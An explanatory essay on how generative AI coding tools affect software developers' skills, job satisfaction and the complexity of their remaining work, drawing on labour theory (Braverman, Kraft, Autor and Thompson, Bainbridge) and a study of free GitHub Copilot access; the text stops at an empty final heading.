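# How generative AI changes software developers' work: skills, job satisfaction and the complexity of what remains

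## What developers do, what AI tools take over, and what deskilling means

Software developers design, build and maintain computer programs. They held about 1.7 million jobs in the United States in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Since 2022 many of them have worked with generative AI, which produces text or program code from a description in ordinary language. These systems now write much of the code that developers used to type. From May to July 2026, the toolmaker JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). On average, they estimated that AI had written about 47% of their previous month's code in full and that they had written about 27% with no AI help.

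People disagree about whether generative AI will leave developers supervising a machine or let them move on to better problems. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because developers do more than write code and partly because "deskilling" has two meanings, either of which can happen without the other.

### One feature from request to release

Suppose a clinic's website lets patients book appointments, and patients also want to move them online instead of phoning. A developer first settles the details with the clinic's staff, such as whether a patient may move an appointment an hour before it starts and whether the freed slot goes to the next person on a waiting list. The team records the result as an issue, which is an entry in a shared list of tasks. Developers then design the change by working out which parts of the system to modify and how to stop two patients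 from taking the same slot at the same moment.

Coding starts only at this point. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how it works on GitHub, a platform where developers store code and coordinate their work. The developer works on a branch, a separate line of the code, so that the main version stays unchanged. Related changes are saved together as a commit, a recorded step that the team can reverse. Along the way, the developer tests the feature, usually with small programs that check that the new function works and that the old ones still do. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues inspect before it joins the main code. During this inspection, known as code review, they may ask for changes before they merge the work. The team later packages merged changes into a numbered release.

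Maintenance comes after that and has no end date. When the clinic changes its opening hours, or the clocks go back in October and every appointment shifts by an hour, someone has to reopen code that a colleague wrote two years ago.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists similar duties for developers (users' needs, design, testing, documentation, maintenance) and says that writing code is "not their primary responsibility". It has a separate occupation for people who write, modify and test code, which had 121,200 jobs in 2024 according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*. That is about one programmer for every fourteen developers, so developers must write a great deal of code themselves, and the work is less neatly divided than the official categories suggest. The Bureau still expects employment in the two occupations to move in opposite directions, with programmers' jobs falling 6% from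 2024 to 2034 and developers' jobs rising 10% from 2025 to 2035.

Estimates of how much of the week developers spend writing code depend heavily on what counts as coding. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 developers at Microsoft in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities. Coding new features took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication (12%) and not much more than debugging, or finding the causes of faults (9%). Only 8% of the developers invited replied, and a security drive was under way at the company, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which coding took more than 60% of working time, but that figure includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). By the Microsoft figures, a tool that wrote all the code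 for new features would still leave developers with almost nine tenths of their week's work.

### Three generations of tools

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) traces help with typing code to 1996, when a Microsoft editor began to suggest the names of available functions by looking them up in a table. This help changed in 2021 with Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on public code. Given written descriptions of 164 small programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt. GitHub built its Copilot tool on Codex, opened a preview in June 2021 and made the product generally available in June 2022.

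Copilot began as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines of code while the developer types. The developer still goes through the program line by line and accepts or ignores each suggestion.

Coding agents spread from early 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, either alongside the developer or on its own. When an agent such as Cursor or Claude Code works alongside the developer, the developer describes a task, watches, and approves or corrects the changes. The agent searches the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. Some users stopped reading the code. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named that habit "vibe coding" in February 2025, and Michels and colleagues use the term only for people who judge a program by running it. A developer who has an AI tool write every line but reviews and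 understands all of it is not vibe coding.

Agents that work alone followed within months. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one to which developers can assign an issue as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote computer, finds the relevant code, changes it, runs tests and submits a draft pull request. Codex (OpenAI has reused the name for its agent) and Claude Code can work either way, so Demirer and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of agent by how large the task is and how closely the developer supervises it.

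Demirer and colleagues, who found that large gains in code shrink on the way to a release, also set out which layers of production each generation reaches:

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits and pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | Speeds up the developer | No role | No role | No role |
| Agent working alongside (early 2025) | Produces them; developer reviews | Produces them; developer reviews | Speeds up the developer | No role |
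| Agent working alone (May 2025) | Produces them, with or without review | Produces them, with or without review | Produces them, with or without review | No role |

In the clinic's case, autocomplete would finish the line of code that checks whether a slot is free. An agent working alongside the developer would write the whole change as the developer watched, and an agent working alone would prepare a pull request while the developer was away. The scheme starts at lines of code, so it does not cover agreeing on what the clinic wants. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the same logic would apply to design, where an AI tool can generate candidate designs but a person has to choose among them.

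By late 2026 agents complete substantial tasks unaided, but their success varies widely from task to task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents at OpenAI finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found fast progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker results on tasks that need judgement. Its staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

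Nearly all professional developers now use agents, but how much they rely on them varies widely. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), from the same survey of 15,000, reports that 90% of professional developers use agents at work at least weekly and 68% use them daily. About 22% of developers have agents write over four fifths of their code, while about 23% still write most of it by hand. These figures are developers' own estimates for a month of work, given in broad ranges, and JetBrains notes that the average shares can add up to more than 100%. They are still good enough to show that developers who use AI differ widely in how much of their code they leave to it.

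### Deskilling of the job and skill loss in a person

Deskilling of the job means that a job comes to require less skill, training or judgement. The labour theorist Harry Braverman made this idea famous in 1974. Skill loss means that a person can do less unaided because they are out of practice. Newspapers and developers call both "deskilling", but either can happen without the other.

Suppose the firm behind the clinic's website hands all code writing to agents and reduces one developer's job to comparing each pull request with a checklist. The firm has deskilled the job, because a newcomer could now learn it in two weeks. But the developer who holds it has twenty years of experience and spends her weekends writing a chess program by hand, so she still codes as well as she ever did.

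Her colleague is in the opposite position, because he has lost skill although his job has not been deskilled. He designs the booking system, directs several agents at once and decides what is safe to release, and his job requires more judgement than it did in 2022. But he has not written a database query himself for a year, and when the AI service goes down, he needs an afternoon to write one that used to take him ten minutes.

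Deskilling of the job and skill loss in the person call for different evidence. To detect deskilling, a researcher has to look at how long training takes, who can do the work, and which decisions the worker still makes. To detect skill loss, a researcher has to measure the same person's unassisted skill, meaning how well they perform without the AI tool, at least twice. A beginner who relied on AI from the first day and never learned to write a query has not lost that skill. That gap may be just as serious for an employer, but a study of skill loss in experienced developers would not detect it.

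### Routine, complex and creative work

Routine work follows known steps and needs little judgement, such as adding a twelfth box to a form on the clinic's website. Complex work has many interdependent parts or unclear goals, and needs judgement. Creative work produces something new and useful, such as an original design or a new kind of project.

Complex work and creative work are different, but people making predictions about AI often confuse them. Suppose that once or twice a month, two patients turn up at a clinic for the same appointment. A developer spends four days tracing the fault through the website, the database, the reminder service and the clinic's old scheduling program, whose records disagree with one another. The fix is a two-line lock that any textbook describes. The work was complex, but it created nothing new. Creative work can also be simple. Someone notices that most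 people who move an appointment want an earlier one, and adds a button that offers the first free slot. Coming up with the idea is the hard part, and an agent could build the button in minutes.

If AI tools take over the routine work, the work that remains isn't necessarily creative. It may be finding faults, reading other people's code, or working out what the clinic meant. Developers also prefer some complex tasks to others. Kumar and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft wanted more time for designing systems and less for debugging, though both can be complex. Writing code isn't all routine either. It ranges from nearly mechanical work to problems that take days of thought, and a tool that takes over the writing takes over some of both.

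### Job satisfaction, liking the tool and feeling productive

Job satisfaction is a worker's own overall evaluation of the job, but surveys about AI often measure something narrower. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days and found them generally satisfied with their AI tools, above all for monotonous and repetitive tasks. This doesn't show whether they were satisfied with their jobs, since a person can like a new tool and still want to leave, or complain about the tool every day in a job they love. Kumar and colleagues came closer by asking about satisfaction and productivity in separate questions, but they asked about the past week, which may not reflect how developers feel about the job overall.

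Feeling productive is a separate matter, and it is not a reliable guide to being productive. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which sixteen developers believed that an AI tool had made them 20% more productive, when their tasks had taken 19% longer. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but people are presumably no better at judging how long their own work takes.

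Researchers also study developer experience, meaning how the work feels day to day, and often measure it by mental effort, uninterrupted concentration (flow) and speed of feedback. Developers can produce more without the work feeling better. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey of technical staff who use coding agents. The hours they said they had saved correlated fairly well with their ratings of overall productivity (0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) but hardly at all with their ratings of mental load (0.11). While 51% said agents had lightened their mental load, 31% said agents had made it heavier. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired".

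### Three predictions

One prediction is that work will become more routine, because developers will only approve and patch what a machine has written. Another is that it will become less satisfying, because the tools will take over the tasks that many people entered the field to do. A more optimistic prediction, from an article on the engineering site LeadDev, is that work will shift to harder and more creative tasks, as developers write fewer lines themselves and spend more time defining problems and reviewing plans.

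These three claims concern different things and could all be true at once, even inside the firm that runs the clinic's website, though people usually argue for only one of them. The woman with the checklist has more routine work than before. Her colleague who directs the agents has harder and more creative work, but he may enjoy it less if writing the code was what he liked about the job.

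## Why theories of automation predict opposite outcomes

Some people fear that developers will end up approving what a machine has written. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith and pipefitter, made a similar case about factories and offices in 1974. Economists have since developed theories in which automation can make a job more skilled, and a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms argued that it can make a job both duller and harder. These theories conflict mainly because they make different assumptions about which tasks people end up with and whether people stay good at work they rarely do.

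### Braverman: managers take over the planning

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* starts with a skilled worker who both plans and does the job. This worker controls the pace, because a manager who doesn't know the best way to do the work cannot insist on a faster method.

Managers therefore try to learn what the worker knows. Braverman's main example is Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", who began experimenting on metal-cutting at the Midvale Steel Company in 1880. Taylor counted twelve variables in a machinist's work at the lathe, including the speed of the machine, the shape of the tool and the thickness of the shaving. His tests took 26 years and used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination of these variables, and his machinists then had to follow instructions based on the tests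 instead of relying on their own experience.

Once managers have the knowledge, they can plan the work themselves and have workers only carry it out. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He thought it applied to mental work too, since an employer can divide office work the same way Taylor divided work at the lathe.

Dividing the job also makes it cheaper. Braverman drew on Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, who observed that someone who does a whole job must be skilled enough for its hardest part. If the employer splits the job up, only one person needs that skill, and the employer can pay the others less. Taylor's purpose, in Braverman's words, was "to cheapen the worker by decreasing his training and enlarging his output".

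Workers then lose both skill and bargaining power. They follow instructions without learning the reasons for them, and the employer can easily replace them. Braverman noticed that this also creates a problem for the employer, because clerks in an office run this way can no longer deal with errors and special cases.

The developer with the checklist at the clinic's software firm fits this account closely, because someone else has decided what a good change looks like and a lower-paid newcomer could replace her.

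Braverman did not think machines made this outcome inevitable. A single machine now performs all the steps that Adam Smith's pin-makers divided among themselves, and Braverman thought a group of workers could share its design, repair and operation. But he expected owners to divide the work again. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* (2024) extends the point to AI, which could broaden people's jobs but is used by employers to divide them further. If that is right, we cannot predict the future of a developer's job from the tool's abilities alone.

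### Kraft's programmers, and what happened to them

The sociologist Philip Kraft applied Braverman's argument to software in *Programmers and Managers* (1977). He wrote that employers were trying to simplify and standardise programming until machines could do it, and that most programmers already just carried out work that others assigned (quoted in Ensmenger and Aspray, *Software as Labor Process*, 2002).

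Kraft saw three methods of the time as tools for this. Structured programming limited programmers to a few standard ways of ordering a program's steps. Modular programming let them assemble prewritten parts instead of writing new ones. The chief programmer team placed a group under one senior programmer, much as a surgical team works under a surgeon.

Three years earlier, in *Pushing Professionalism* (1974), Kraft himself had reported that programmers had so far resisted this kind of control. Programming was hard to learn and had few fixed rules, and most managers could not tell a well-written program from a bad one. This is a serious problem for Braverman's argument, which depends on managers collecting the worker's knowledge before they take over the planning, because a manager who can't judge a program can hardly write instructions for producing one.

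Employers did try to deskill programming. Ensmenger and Aspray describe how General Electric promoted a compiler (a program that translates readable code into machine instructions) as a way for managers to do their own programming. IBM advertised its PL/1 language with "Susie Meyers", a young woman who had never programmed before. Yet employers still complained of developer shortages in the 1990s, and Ensmenger and Aspray conclude that Kraft had mistaken managers' hopes for what was happening. Fast-growing demand can produce a shortage even in unskilled work, so the complaints alone don't show that programming remained skilled. But employers said they lacked experienced and capable developers, which is hard to reconcile with a deskilled trade.

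The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already offered an explanation in *A book review* (1978). He argued that machines had taken over much of the clerical tedium of programming and left the non-routine part. Customers meanwhile wanted more ambitious software, so the profession needed more sophisticated people. Dijkstra was a leading advocate of structured programming, so he was not a neutral reviewer. He accused Kraft of giving almost no evidence, though his own evidence drew largely on the managers he had met.

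*The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, judged most of Kraft's predictions wrong about three decades after his book appeared. Software had become more complex, and managers still had not brought its maintenance under control. The column also counted the disappearance of structured programming against him, but it would be fairer to say that the practice became so normal that people stopped naming it. Programmers almost everywhere now structure their code that way, and the job still takes years to learn.

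Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer who had made a case like Kraft's in 1979, defended the thesis twenty years later. *On Twenty-Five Years With Braverman's 'Labor and Monopoly Capital'* argues that critics confuse particular cases of deskilling with a general tendency for managers to control work. The distinction has some merit, since a developer may need to understand five systems and still have no say over what to work on next. But if the theory is about control, it no longer firmly predicts that skill will fall, and rising skill no longer counts against it. The relevant evidence would then be about quotas, monitoring and pace.

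Neither side has good evidence about ordinary programmers' daily work because, as Ensmenger and Aspray point out, the surviving sources come mostly from managers. Still, the history shows that employers can want a deskilled workforce for decades, and buy tools meant to produce one, without getting it.

### Tasks and expertise

Economists usually begin with the tasks in a job and say less about managers' motives. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed what economists now call the task model, in which computers take over routine tasks, those with rules precise enough to program, and people keep the rest. Autor and Thompson (2025) write in *Expertise* that in such models automation lowers pay by taking work away from people and raises it by making them more productive, so pay may rise or fall overall.

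The task model partly supports the hopeful prediction about developers, since a job that loses its routine tasks becomes less routine. But the tasks that remain may not require much skill. Greeting patients at a clinic's front desk, for example, is hard to automate even though almost anyone can do it.

Autor and Thompson built their theory around this gap, and they illustrate it with two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the more demanding part of their work, such as checking prices and records, and kept counting and stocking. A theory that looks only at how much of a job computers can do would expect similar results for both, but their fortunes diverged between 1980 and 2018:

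| Occupation (US) | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Two assumptions produce this pattern in Autor and Thompson's model. People can do any task up to their own level of expertise and none above it, and employers can't easily split up a job, so each worker must be able to do every task that hasn't been automated. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. When it removes the simpler tasks, the job consists more of work that fewer people can do well, so pay rises and employment falls.

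Autor and Thompson's second assumption is that many tasks belong together because handing them over is too awkward. Braverman assumed almost the reverse, that employers could and would split jobs into cheap pieces. Autor and Thompson's example is the business traveller, who files the expense claim because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. Much of software development is like this. The developer who agreed with the clinic's staff that nobody may move an appointment in the hour before it starts is also the best person to notice when the code allows it.

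To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, then looked at pay and employment in 303 occupations. Relative to other occupations, pay tended to fall and employment tended to rise in those that lost expert tasks, and the opposite tended to happen in those that lost inexpert tasks. Separately from these changes in expertise, employment tended to fall in occupations that lost tasks overall.

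This evidence is much broader than Kraft's, but it covers an earlier kind of automation and can be explained in other ways. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs simply because computers made them so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

### A job with five tasks

Suppose a developer's job consists of five equally weighted tasks, ranked from 1 to 5 by difficulty, meaning the expertise each requires. Task 1 is adding a box to a form, task 2 is writing simple tests, task 3 is writing a search feature for free appointments, task 4 is tracing a double booking through several systems, and task 5 is deciding how those systems should share their records.

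| Tasks automated | Tasks left | Average difficulty | Hardest task left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 4 |

The tool takes over two of the five tasks in each automated case, so a measure of how much of the job AI can do is always 40%. But automating tasks 1 and 2 raises the average for the remaining tasks to 4, while automating tasks 4 and 5 lowers it to 2.

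The average isn't enough, because in the last row it stays at 3 even though people who could never manage task 5 can now do the job. In the second row, the hardest task is still 5, so strictly nobody who qualified before is now shut out. Fewer people will suit the job only if competence is a matter of degree. A developer who is quick at forms and shaky on system design can get by while forms fill part of the week, but not once design and fault-finding fill all of it.

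The job's average difficulty rises in this example because the easy tasks are gone. The remaining tasks are neither new nor harder than they were before.

### Which case coding resembles

One view is that coding is among the easier tasks in software development. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They argue that AI reduces the work of execution, while people still deliver the finished product and decide what to build. If they are right, developers are in the same position as the accounting clerks.

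Narayanan and Kapoor's division closely resembles Braverman's separation of conception from execution, but it has the opposite result for the worker. Braverman's workers were left with the execution. If an agent does the execution, the developer can keep the conception, unless managers take that too, as they did from the woman with the checklist.

People have underrated coding before, though. Ensmenger and Aspray describe a six-step scheme for programming that Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann published in the late 1940s. Scientists, mostly men, would do the first five steps, and "coders", mostly women, would do the supposedly mechanical sixth, writing the finished plan in a form the machine could read. On ENIAC, an early electronic computer, much of the thinking turned out to happen in that last step. The coders often had to rework the analysis before they could finish the code, and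 they had to understand the machine well enough to tell a hardware fault from a mistake in the program.

There is also a good argument that coding belongs among the expert tasks, because having to learn it has kept most people out of the occupation. If a clinic receptionist who knows exactly how rebooking should work can describe it to an agent and get a safe, working feature, then the need to learn coding no longer protects developers' pay.

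Both views can be right, because the same task may be the expert part of one occupation and a supporting part of another. Coding is most of the job for people the US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies as programmers, but a smaller share for those it classifies as developers. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) makes this point about AI in general, arguing that it can raise the barriers to some occupations and open others to more people. Under the paper's model, if AI takes over the expert part of a programmer's job, the loss of expertise alone should lower pay and increase the number of jobs, but the Bureau expects programmers' jobs to decline. The paper also finds that occupations shrink when they lose tasks, which may explain the difference.

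The answer can also change as the tools improve. If AI takes over the tasks in the five-task job from easiest to hardest, the average difficulty of the remaining tasks rises from 3 to 3.5, 4, 4.5 and finally 5, and the developer spends more and more time on the hardest problems. Once AI can also do task 5, no expert work remains.

In Autor and Thompson's formal model, similarly, people in an occupation gain while automation takes over their simpler tasks. Once it takes over the last expert task, anyone can do the generic work that is left, so newcomers arrive and pay falls to the level of other unskilled jobs. A long period of harder, better-paid work would therefore not prove that developers were safe from deskilling, since the model predicts such a period before deskilling occurs.

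Two things could prevent this outcome. First, Narayanan and Kapoor think that more capable AI will not be enough on its own to take deciding and delivering away from people. Second, jobs also gain tasks. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) summarises research by Autor and three colleagues that found that new kinds of work create demand for scarce expertise and pay a premium for it. In the example, a developer who has handed over tasks 1 to 3 might gain a task 6, such as designing the limits within which a dozen agents may change the booking system.

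AI agents' success still varies widely from task to task, so they may take over some expert tasks before some easier ones. So far, developers who also design seem closer to the accounting clerks' case, while people paid mainly to turn someone else's plan into code seem closer to the inventory clerks'.

### Bainbridge: the hard cases get harder

The economists' models assume that a person who can do task 5 today will still be able to do it after years without doing tasks 1 to 3. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned this kind of assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power networks and aircraft. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks may not form a sensible job, and usually consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

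Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argues that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may have become inexperienced. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

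Knowledge fades as well, and people build it mainly by using it and seeing the results. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system starts without that understanding. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later generations would lack those skills.

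Watching an automatic system is no easier, because people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Asking the operator to check the system is also logically difficult, because the company installed it to do the job better than the operator.

If Bainbridge is right, the difficulty scores in the five-task example aren't fixed. A developer who no longer adds boxes to forms or writes simple tests may find task 5 harder than when she did all five, because the small tasks kept her knowledge of the system up to date. Her remaining work would then be harder than the table's average of 4.

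The problem is milder in software than in a chemical plant, because a reviewer can leave a pull request until tomorrow, run the tests again or reverse the change. Today's agents also make enough mistakes to keep a reviewer alert. Software work most resembles running a plant when the booking system fails and the developer on duty has to repair code she has never read. The resemblance will grow as agents improve, because reviewers will have fewer errors to find and less practice at finding them. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

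Braverman and Bainbridge therefore describe a similar worker, someone who watches a system and can't handle its exceptions, but they disagree about how much training the job needs. Braverman expected employers to spend less on training because routine operation doesn't require it. Bainbridge thought the job needs more because somebody still has to deal with the failures. Both can be true of the same firm, which may save money on training until a serious fault occurs that its workers can't handle.

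Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies of operators and pilots, and it contains no measurements of programmers. None of these theories explains whether people will enjoy the work, which depends on other things, such as how much they liked the tasks they gave up. They do make different predictions about the job itself:

| Theory | Task difficulty | Discretion | Training time | Pay |
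|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braverman and Kraft | Falls for most workers, while a few do the planning | Falls | Shortens | Falls |
| Task model | Work becomes less routine, but not always more skilled | No clear prediction | Depends on which tasks remain | May rise or fall |
| Autor and Thompson, when AI takes the easier tasks | Average rises | No clear prediction | Stays long or lengthens | Rises, with fewer jobs |
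| Autor and Thompson, when AI takes the harder tasks | Average falls | No clear prediction | Shortens | Falls, with more jobs |
| Bainbridge | Long dull stretches, with rare cases that become harder | Little while watching, much in an emergency | The need grows as failures become rarer | Workers may insist on high pay after the job has lost its skilled content |

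## Where the time saved on coding goes

Theories of automation are mostly about how hard the remaining tasks are. But a developer who saves three hours on a feature also has to decide how to use them. She can write more code, answer the requests that have piled up, take on a small job that nobody would otherwise have done, or go home early. People who expect AI to improve the job usually assume the time will go to better work.

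### A model of the choice

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) presents an economic model of how a developer divides her limited capacity between coding and project management, which includes sorting requests and reviewing other people's changes. In the model, AI reduces the effort that coding takes, and the developer then chooses the mix of the two that she values most.

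The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one kind of work can replace another. If it is above 1, the developer tends to shift toward whichever kind now takes less time. If it is below 1, the developer mostly needs to do both kinds together.

Let H be the developer's capacity in hours, p the cost of a coding task relative to a management task, σ the elasticity, and b the weight she gives to management relative to coding. If a management task takes one hour, she completes these numbers of tasks:

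Coding tasks = H × p^(−σ) / (p^(1−σ) + b)

Management tasks = H × b / (p^(1−σ) + b)

With equal weights (b = 1), dividing the first formula by the second gives p^(−σ) coding tasks for every management task. Each coding task takes p hours, so the ratio of coding hours to management hours is p^(1−σ). If AI halves the time each coding task takes, to p = 1/2, the ratio of tasks becomes 2^σ and the ratio of hours becomes 2^(σ−1).

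The first ratio is above 1 at any elasticity above zero, so coding always makes up more of the completed tasks than before. The second is above 1 only if the elasticity is above 1. Here is what happens to a developer with a 40-hour week who used to complete twenty one-hour tasks of each kind:

| Case | Coding hours | Coding's share of hours | Coding tasks | Management tasks | Coding's share of tasks |
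|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Elasticity 2 | 26.7 | 67% | 53.3 | 13.3 | 80% |
| Elasticity 1 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 16.6 | 41% | 33.1 | 23.4 | 59% |

The elasticity might be 2 for someone who runs a free software project in the evenings. When coding gets easier, she writes more code and lets the requests wait. It is probably closer to 0.5 for the developer at the clinic's software firm, because every feature he adds to the booking system needs a conversation with the clinic's staff and a check by a colleague. If he builds features faster, he has more of those conversations.

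The bottom row also explains how two studies of the same developer could appear to contradict each other. An activity log would show 33 completed coding tasks instead of 20, with coding rising from 50% to 59% of all completed tasks. A survey would show that he spends 41% of his week on coding instead of 50%. So GitHub logs that show more coding and surveys in which developers report spending less time writing code can both be accurate.

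The elasticity matters more as the tools improve. If agents made coding ten times faster, it would take 91% of the developer's hours at an elasticity of 2 and 24% at 0.5.

The model leaves out the option of using the saved time to work less, because the developer's capacity is fixed and she uses all of it. She also chooses her own mix of work, whereas an employee often has to take the next item on the list.

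### Free Copilot for some developers

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the model on people who do choose their own work. When GitHub began to sell Copilot at $10 a month, it gave the tool free to developers who maintained popular open-source projects. GitHub ranked the projects to decide who qualified. It kept the formula and the cut-off secret, and developers found out whether they qualified only when they applied.

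This created a natural experiment. In GitHub's *Inside the research*, the economist Sam Boysel, who co-wrote the paper, imagines a million ranked projects with a cut-off halfway down. The first and last projects would be very different, but numbers 499,999 and 500,001 would be much alike, except that only developers on number 499,999 would get Copilot free. If the two groups of developers behave differently, Copilot is the likely reason.

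The full data cover 187,489 developers, week by week, from July 2022 to July 2024. The main estimates use only the first year and the roughly 5,500 developers within 100 places of the cut-off. Hoffmann and colleagues counted each developer's public actions on GitHub. Coding meant uploading changes, opening pull requests, and starting or copying projects. Project management included handling issues and reviewing pull requests.

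Free access raised coding from 43.4% to 48.8% of a developer's actions, a relative increase of 12.4%. Project management fell from 40.2% to 30.2%, a relative drop of 24.9%.

Coding therefore gained only about half of the share that project management lost. Most of the rest went to "starring", which means bookmarking someone else's project with one click. Starring rose by 4.5 percentage points, nearly as much as coding. These are shares of actions, not of time, and starring can't have taken up anything like that much of anyone's week. Eastwood's *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time* nevertheless reports the results as changes in how long developers spent on each kind of work.

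### More solo work and more new projects

Developers with free access also worked more on their own. Most of the rise in coding came from uploading changes directly, which needs nobody's permission, while pull requests to other people's projects fell slightly. They reviewed fewer pull requests and asked for fewer reviews, but they closed more issues. Developers without free access worked alongside 22 people on average, and those with it worked alongside 17 fewer, a drop of 79%. The drop is 49% after adjusting for differences such as experience and number of followers, so the size of this effect is quite uncertain.

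Hoffmann and colleagues think developers were asking Copilot questions they would once have asked each other. Frank Nagle, a co-author, told Eastwood there had been a "retreat away from teamwork" and wondered whether it was good or bad.

Developers also explored more. Those with free access had contact with 62% more projects that were new to them (44% after the same adjustment) and returned to old projects about 9% less. They also came across 19% more programming languages. These results give some support to the hope that AI will free developers to try new things, although work on a new project isn't necessarily creative.

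The changes were larger for less able developers, as judged by four rough measures: time on GitHub, number of followers, number of badges, and how large a part they played in their projects. Among those with newer accounts, coding's share rose by 11.2 points and project management's fell by 16.0, compared with 2.5 and 6.7 points among those with older accounts. These measures reflect prominence or experience more than skill, and everyone in the comparison helped to run a project good enough for GitHub to rank, so even the less able developers were not typical beginners.

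### How much of this to believe

Nagle told Eastwood that AI had let people do more of the work they like and less of the work they have to do. Open-source maintainers tend to prefer coding to managing, so the estimates, if right, are strong evidence that people spend the saved time on work they like better.

The direction may well be right, but the main estimates look too large. Near the cut-off, about 16% of developers with free access used Copilot at all during the first year, compared with 10% of those without it. Even if every user in the first group had started with an average amount of project management and given it up completely, the group's share of project management would have fallen by only about 6 points, but the estimated fall is 10. Some of the effect could have spread to teammates who didn't use Copilot, or the two groups could have differed in some other way.

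To account for lasting differences between the groups, Hoffmann and colleagues also compared how each group's behaviour changed from the year before Copilot's release to the year after. In this test, coding's share rose by 0.8% and project management's fell by 3.6%. They present this as support for the main result, but although the effects are in the same direction, they are a small fraction of the size. Effects this small are about what one would expect when free access persuaded only six more developers in a hundred to try the tool. Even by the main method, the effects shrank after the first year, to about 2.5% for coding and 8% for project management.

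*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot raised code contributions to open-source projects by 5.9%, which also suggests a modest effect.

The data cover only public work, and about 46% of Copilot use took place in weeks when the developer did nothing in public. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated the tool's effects. That would follow if developers behaved the same way in private, but private projects often have fewer requests from strangers to manage.

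Hoffmann and colleagues also conclude that the elasticity is above 1, because project management's share fell. That doesn't follow, since in their model its share of completed tasks falls at any elasticity above zero. The raw counts are better evidence. Developers with free access to Copilot logged about 94 more coding actions and 68 fewer project management actions, and in the model the number of management tasks falls only when the elasticity is above 1. But if Copilot answered questions that used to become GitHub issues, there was also less management to do, and the count could have fallen without developers choosing code over management.

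For software that has to reach users, the two kinds of work are probably harder to substitute for each other. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort. Their estimate concerns people and AI tools rather than two tasks done by one person, so it can't go directly into the formulas above. But it suggests that faster coding is a poor substitute for the human work between writing a change and releasing it.

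The experiment also studied autocomplete as used by leading open-source contributors. GitHub's records don't show how employees whose managers set their priorities would spend time saved by an agent. Hoffmann and colleagues found similar effects for developers who used a company email address (coding up 15.9%, project management down 21.9%), but those figures also cover only public actions on open-source projects.

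### Valuable and tedious work

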